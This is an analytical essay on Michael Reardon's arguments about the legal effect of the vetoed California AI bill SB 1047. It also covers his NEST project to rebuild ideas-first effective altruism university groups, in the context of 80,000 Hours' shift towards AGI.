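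Reardon worried about cases in which one company releases a model, others retrain it, and somebody at the end of the chain uses it to do harm. A court then has to decide whether the original developer is too far removed to be responsible. He feared that courts would take the bill's failure as a sign that legislators wanted a close link between developer and harm, and so would favour developers when the link was loose. When Koehler asked whether developers might now face less liability than if nobody had proposed the bill, Reardon said yes.

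SB 1047 would have clarified some things, but it would also have created new duties, such as the audits, and let the state's Attorney General sue over them. Existing law doesn't make people pay for every harm they cause. California's general negligence rule, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis cites, requires a lack of ordinary care. The bill would have left that rule in place, since it stated that its duties added to existing ones and did not limit existing rights or remedies. So it is hard to argue that California rejected ordinary liability by rejecting the bill.

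California's courts also give failed bills little weight. Later rulings cite the California Supreme Court's *Grupe Development Co. v. Superior Court* (1993) on this point. One, *California Court Reporters Assn. v. Judicial Council*, treats unadopted proposals as weak evidence of what legislators intended. Another, *DeVita v. County of Napa*, allows "only limited inferences" from bills the legislature failed to enact.

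Even courts that draw only limited inferences from dead bills still draw some, and other courts draw broader ones. The legal essay *Against Interpreting Dead Bills* criticises the Supreme Court of Washington for misreading legislators' intentions in a 2018 case about construction near water. Reardon was probably right that a company's lawyers would at least try the argument.

The veto makes it a poor one, though. Reardon noted that the legislature had liked the bill and only the governor had not, but he thought the outcome still counted because the veto is part of the process. Yet Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. These reasons have nothing to do with how closely a developer must be linked to a harm. He also wrote that bad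 actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. A judge would find no support in his message for protecting developers.

Reardon himself said the failure was not a "super load bearing piece of evidence", and that legislators could repair the damage by passing another bill. With those caveats, his claim is reasonable, but he answered Koehler too confidently. The veto gave developers another argument to make in court, though it is probably weak.

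### Why he made an exception for AI

Reardon, who called himself the most conservative member of 80,000 Hours, usually disliked adding more laws, so Koehler asked why he wanted this one. He explained the general complaint with an example. A child falls onto a railway line in a one-in-ten-million accident, the story makes the news, and legislators everywhere demand fences of a certain height and strength at every crossing. After thousands of such stories, there are so many rules that it takes years to build a station.

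He also gave what he thought was the best conservative case against laws that only clarify existing ones. The old law stays in force, so an agency that wants more staff and a bigger budget can enforce both. He had some sympathy with this argument, but thought AI was different from nearly every other technology. He thought the people who build most technologies control them well and want to make life better, so slowing them down does society a lot of harm. With AI, he saw special reasons to think people might lose control, and that the results could be catastrophic. He said most people thought the bill's $500 million threshold was too low, because the harms that worried them would run to many billions or trillions. With so much at stake, he thought "some light touch regulation" made sense.

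This is a good reason to regulate AI, but it is in tension with his claim that the bill only clarified the law. SB 1047 explicitly added a layer to existing law, which is what the conservative objection is about. Whether the bill was light-touch depends on the measure. Few companies spend $100 million training a model, but those that did would have faced yearly audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and rules updated every year under a new state board. His case for the bill is stronger if he rests it on the size of the danger and admits that the duties were new.

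California tried again and in September 2025 enacted SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Amendments had cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, so courts still have to decide when a developer is too far removed from a harm to be liable for it.

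## NEST and the case for groups built around ideas

NEST grew out of a complaint Reardon made in 2025, his last year at LawAI, that effective altruism was losing sight of its purpose. His blog essay *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* (2025) described people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. He thought many of the movement's most prominent organisations had come to treat AI as practically the only thing that mattered.

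### Motives that nobody mentions

Reardon accepted that dropping the EA label often makes sense, because labels bring unwanted associations and an organisation that wants to change policy needs allies who have no interest in moral philosophy. He agreed that organisations with EA founders had gained better staff, more contacts and more influence by moderating themselves.

He worried that these organisations could end up like a politician who starts out as an idealist, compromises to win each election, and never gets round to the original cause. An organisation might work on mundane questions about AI to earn credibility, planning to turn to existential risk later. By then, many of its staff may never have thought about existential risk, and the founders may be out of practice.

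A reader commenting on the forum copy of *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* suggested several ways this happens. Some people keep gathering influence and never decide it is time to use it. Others change their values slightly with each compromise, or hire outsiders who gradually change the organisation's values. Others pursue status as they always did, but in new circles where preventing extinction doesn't earn it. Reardon thought all of these were happening and reinforcing each other.

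His evidence was thin. The essay opens with a retreat of about 25 people. Three or four were vegetarian, when he would have expected about 70%, and attendees responded to a talk on earning to give with blank politeness. But he labelled the story as fictionalised, and diet is a crude measure of concern for others. One reader who agreed with much of the essay objected that veganism is among the least cost-effective ways to do good. His complaint about BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, was more relevant. He had several times met people who had finished its course and seemed unaware that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Even so, he did not think the movement was in crisis, and he found most of the compromises so far reasonable.

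In *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop*, he also argued that people who never explain what moved them may recruit capable colleagues but will "never reproduce" themselves, so the movement loses their motives when they retire or burn out. Meanwhile, newcomers make up more of the movement each year, and they take it to be whatever someone pitched to them. This argument seems most convincing for student groups, which replace nearly all their members every four years. A research institute with a stable staff and a written mission could probably last longer without much talk of motives.

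Reardon also thought that hiding a connection to effective altruism was bad tactics. "The best optics are honesty, earnestness, and candor," he wrote on the forum as Mjreard, in a discussion of people who call themselves "adjacent" to the movement. He argued that an evasive answer confirms critics' suspicions and looks worse than saying that one is an effective altruist. He thought people who had left the movement should admit that they once belonged and ideally explain what changed.

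He supported this by claiming that nobody cares about EA except its members and a few critics acting in bad faith. When challenged, he admitted that he had overstated this, but he still guessed that only about 20% of people in technology had heard of it. If few people know what EA is, admitting a connection to it does little harm, but few will notice an evasion either. His advice is best for people whose ties are easy to look up, because a journalist who finds a tie they hid will wonder what else they are hiding.

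### 80,000 Hours turns to advanced AI

Reardon's clearest example was his former employer, 80,000 Hours. On March 20, 2025, it announced that it would put its new effort into helping people work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had continued to cover many others.

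80,000 Hours gave its reasons in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). It thought companies could plausibly build AGI soon, that people could still influence the outcome before laws and norms were in place, and that it could help more of them do so. The announcement originally referred to AGI by 2030. In 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade", because it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It gave neither period a probability above 50%.

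80,000 Hours would keep its old articles and podcasts online, and its job board would still list some roles outside AI. But it would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and it would do less to build the EA community. Its advising needed less change because it already gave priority to people interested in AI. 80,000 Hours admitted that other problems would become more neglected and that it was "taking a bet". It still did not think everyone should work on AI, and it hoped others would fill the gaps, for instance with a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

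Reardon took this to mean that 80,000 Hours considered its analysis finished. To him, comparing problems was the core of effective altruism, and an organisation that had done it for over a decade now seemed to be telling people the answer. He asked whether the movement wanted people to work on AI safety or to do the most good. Someone with a real drive to help animals might do more good by helping animals, and the case for working on AI safety might contain a mistake that people would find only through open discussion.

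Arden Koehler, Reardon's former podcast co-host, who ran the organisation's web programme, replied to the essay on the forum. Koehler shared several of his worries but thought Reardon had misdescribed the change. Koehler argued that every organisation has to aim at something more concrete than "the good". 80,000 Hours used to aim at career changes across many problems and now aimed at work that would make AGI go well, but it had chosen both aims for the same reason.

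Koehler also gave examples from inside the organisation. The web team's strategy was to teach readers to think about impact as well as to tell them about AI and help them change jobs, even though this complicated the website and would put some people off. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, had spent several weeks working out which AI problems most needed people. He and his colleagues compared AI-assisted coups, the welfare of digital minds and catastrophic loss of control. Koehler agreed with Reardon that a job with "AI safety" in its title might do little good, and wrote that the analysis was "not done".

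This answer is good for problems within AI but weaker on whether AI deserves priority over malaria or factory farming, since 80,000 Hours had largely stopped researching careers in those fields. The organisation planned to look for signs that its strategy was failing, but evidence that some other problem deserves more attention is harder to find if nobody is looking for it. Koehler also guessed, in another forum comment, that the organisation would contribute at least slightly less to the growth of effective altruism than it otherwise would have.

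Reardon later responded to a complaint that 80,000 Hours now listed bizarre priorities. He agreed that EA had lost something but conceded that the organisation had a strong argument that the world had gained enough to make up for it. The people it attracted to AI safety and other unusual problems might do more good than those it put off would have done. He added that sometimes the best thing, even by EA's own standards, is to stop comparing causes and act. If he is right about that, 80,000 Hours may have chosen correctly and still left a gap for someone else to fill.

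### The plan for NEST

In March 2026 Reardon announced on the forum that he was starting a project to revive in-person groups and wanted a co-founder. He thought the movement had been trying out a more professional, less philosophical approach to AI safety when FTX collapsed, and that nearly everyone embarrassed by the collapse then switched to that approach. He wanted newcomers to hear the whole argument from the beginning, so they could disagree with it and perhaps improve it.

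He said that when he asked the people he most admired how they had come to their work, their answers were usually the same. They had wanted to do good, read the philosopher Peter Singer and old 80,000 Hours articles, argued about abstractions and formed their own views. This is some evidence that ideas can produce leaders. But he presumably met many of these people through effective altruism, so his sample would miss people who took other routes.

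Sarah Bluhm, who had worked on CEA's university groups team, became the co-founder. The pair set out their offer to organisers that June in *Building Ideas-First EA* (2026). They would coach organisers individually, run multi-day workshops, help plan events and reading programmes, find speakers, advise group members, and visit campuses to speak. Each group could get up to $20,000 for expenses. Reardon wanted the groups to have good food and pleasant rooms because they would be competing with consulting firms' cocktail parties.

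The teaching material consists of a list of about 200 concepts from economics, philosophy, game theory and statistics, and a library of about 200 articles. The list was still a draft in June. One reader suggested adding concepts such as revealed preferences (what people's choices show that they want) and the objection that a moral theory demands too much, and Reardon agreed that he should have included them.

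His plans for the number of groups varied. In *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop* he expected to work with five to ten university groups and hold three workshops for a wider range of organisers. In June he and Bluhm named 13 places of particular interest, including Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Toronto, and said they would concentrate on seven universities. They might also hire four to seven full-time organisers, each covering one or two of the seven. Reardon thought a full-time organiser would be worth the money at every university on his list, and that the hard part was finding people with the judgement and energy for the job. When a reader asked why he had left out Oxford, Cambridge and other leading universities abroad, he answered that both founders were American and that Europe was too far away for such close support.

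Bluhm's test for a good group, proposed in *Pluralistic EA Stewardship* (2026), was whether someone devoted to global health and someone devoted to AI governance would both feel they belonged. Bluhm wanted organisers to look for people who already find the ideas appealing rather than spend time persuading those who don't. NEST would approve funding liberally and leave most decisions to the organisers.

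### From a first event to a discussion

A student might first meet the group at a campus table where the organisers are giving away money. In one version, the group donates 20 cents for every push-up, and the student picks the charity from a list covering several causes. Someone asks the student to explain the choice, then offers a sign-up form for the mailing list and a one-to-one conversation. *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop* also suggests meetups for fans of popular science channels and talks with titles like "Should Vegans Eat Beef?"

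The student then talks with a member of the group's board, who mostly tries to find out what the student thinks. Ideally, the board member also suggests one or two ideas or readings that fit the student's interests. For example, if the student chose a malaria charity because it saves lives cheaply, the reading might argue that the same money would prevent far more suffering on farms, though the student doesn't have to agree.

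A student who enjoys this starts coming to discussions, where one member presents a piece of writing or a few prepared remarks and the others respond. In time the student may lead a discussion or design a reading group. Reardon expected organisers who understood a member's values to sometimes recommend a particular job or programme, but he expected that nobody would need to be pushed into one. NEST stays mostly in the background, training the organisers and paying for the event.

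Reardon wrote that a group should count as a wild success if 2% of its campus engaged meaningfully with it, which would be 200 people at a university of 10,000. He also estimated that a campus has at least 20 people who already sympathise with effective altruism, and three to ten times as many who like big questions. If the first group is 20 people, the two together come to between 80 and 220, so even on the high estimate organisers would have to engage nearly all of them to hit 2%. He did not define meaningful engagement, but many groups at the universities on his list had only one to three committed members.

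### The case for recruiting into careers

Reardon contrasted his approach with groups that act as "recruiting funnels" for particular organisations or fields. The best argument for such groups is that time may be short. A student who starts a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030. If AGI arrives between 2030 and 2035, that student will have between zero and about five years of full-time work before it does. A group that helps a first-year student find an AI policy internship could help them do much more useful work in those years than a group that spends two years discussing population ethics. Open discussion is also less necessary if the organisers are already confident of the answer.

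Recruiting groups can also measure their progress more easily. CEA hopes that by 2027 each group in its university pilot will produce at least eight highly engaged graduates a year who are "taking significant actions motivated by EA principles". For a group with 200 engaged students, a quarter of whom graduate each year, that would mean about one in six graduates. CEA calls its approach principles-first, and its target is broader than a list of approved jobs, so it differs less from NEST than the contrast with recruiting funnels suggests.

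When a reader asked how his project differed from CEA's, Reardon said CEA could count a success only if people took certain jobs or actions, whereas he would let people do what they liked with the ideas. "I'm not maximizing impact. I'm maximizing EA ideas," he wrote. He expected impact to follow, and would consider the project a failure if very few people went on to do ambitious and useful work. His measure of success was whether members impressed him with their objections to his views or taught him something important.

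A sceptical donor might reasonably not want to rely on that measure alone, because the founder would be grading his own groups by how interesting he found them. The founder had a fair point that counting placements at a few named organisations discourages people from thinking for themselves, and that some organisers spend too much time on metrics. But NEST could record what its members do a few years later without telling them what to do, and it would need a record like this to check his own condition for failure.

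Another reader objected that half of a group's potential audience thinks AI is clearly the most important thing happening and the other half thinks it is overhyped, so an event that suits one half will tend to bore the other. Reardon replied that a group should be where people form their views on such questions. He thought AI safety workers badly needed to understand why most educated people reject their predictions, and that many of those people had rejected them for bad reasons. The reader agreed that this would make a good session, but asked what the group would do afterwards, when it moved on to concrete problems in AI. Reardon never fully answered. Bluhm's test describes the atmosphere such a group needs, but not what the group should do in later sessions.

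He responded to the case for recruiting mainly by arguing that the world still lacks good ideas. He described the available policies for reducing AI risk as weak, and thought that helping clever people build their own picture of the problem might produce better policies, while filling more jobs would not. Another commenter thought that AI safety jobs were already so competitive that one more applicant added little. If so, steering students towards those jobs is less valuable than people who argue from urgency assume, though it could still be worthwhile for unusually able students or those who would start something new.

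Recruiting groups also have plenty of support. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide drawn from the opinions of 13 groups' organisers, reports that the number of AI safety student groups grew from nearly zero to about 70 within a few years, with many starting as offshoots of EA groups. Will MacAskill observed in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on campuses. A student who already finds the urgency argument convincing can therefore often join an AI safety group. This seems to me the best reason for NEST to do something different, and it holds even if careers-first groups do more good on average.

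Reardon made a similar point when he called community work more neglected than direct work on problems, but he admitted he was biased because community work was what excited him. He generally approves of people following their excitement once the case for impact is strong enough. In the 2025 essay he had gone further, admitting that he cared more about the idea of effective altruism than about impact, and that this was "really not what it's supposed to be about". His arguments may still be right, but this is a reason to want evidence from someone else.

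### Funding, partners and results by late 2026

NEST has money to give away, but its founders do not appear to have said publicly where it comes from. A reader asked about this on the forum in July 2026, in the comments on *Maybe do the thing you wish CEA would do* (alejoacelas, 2026). The reply listed possible funders for community projects in general but did not say who paid for NEST. In the discussion of his March essay, Reardon had described the limited support for causes other than AI that CEA and 80,000 Hours receive from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and wrote that he was choosing to "leverage" it. He also mentioned "my funders", and said he would not judge members by whether they agreed with those funders. These comments suggest a link to Coefficient Giving but do not establish that NEST has a grant from it.

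The founders also do not seem to have published a list of partner groups, grants or full-time hires, or any results from the workshops. The groups at Chicago, Berkeley and Yale that Reardon singled out as thriving were doing well before NEST began. alejoacelas called NEST one of the most exciting projects to come out of effective altruism in recent years, but wrote this only weeks after the June announcement, so the praise was for the plan and for Reardon's evident care about the movement.

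*College EA Meetups Everywhere* (2026), a list on the blog Astral Codex Ten, advertised 79 university meetups in 15 countries that autumn, including one at every place on NEST's list of 13 except the Claremont Colleges. Some of the groups were fragile; Columbia's did not yet have official recognition, and several organisers had not secured a room. The meetups cannot count as a result of NEST's work, because the list does not mention NEST and the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board had carried an open call for volunteers to run them.
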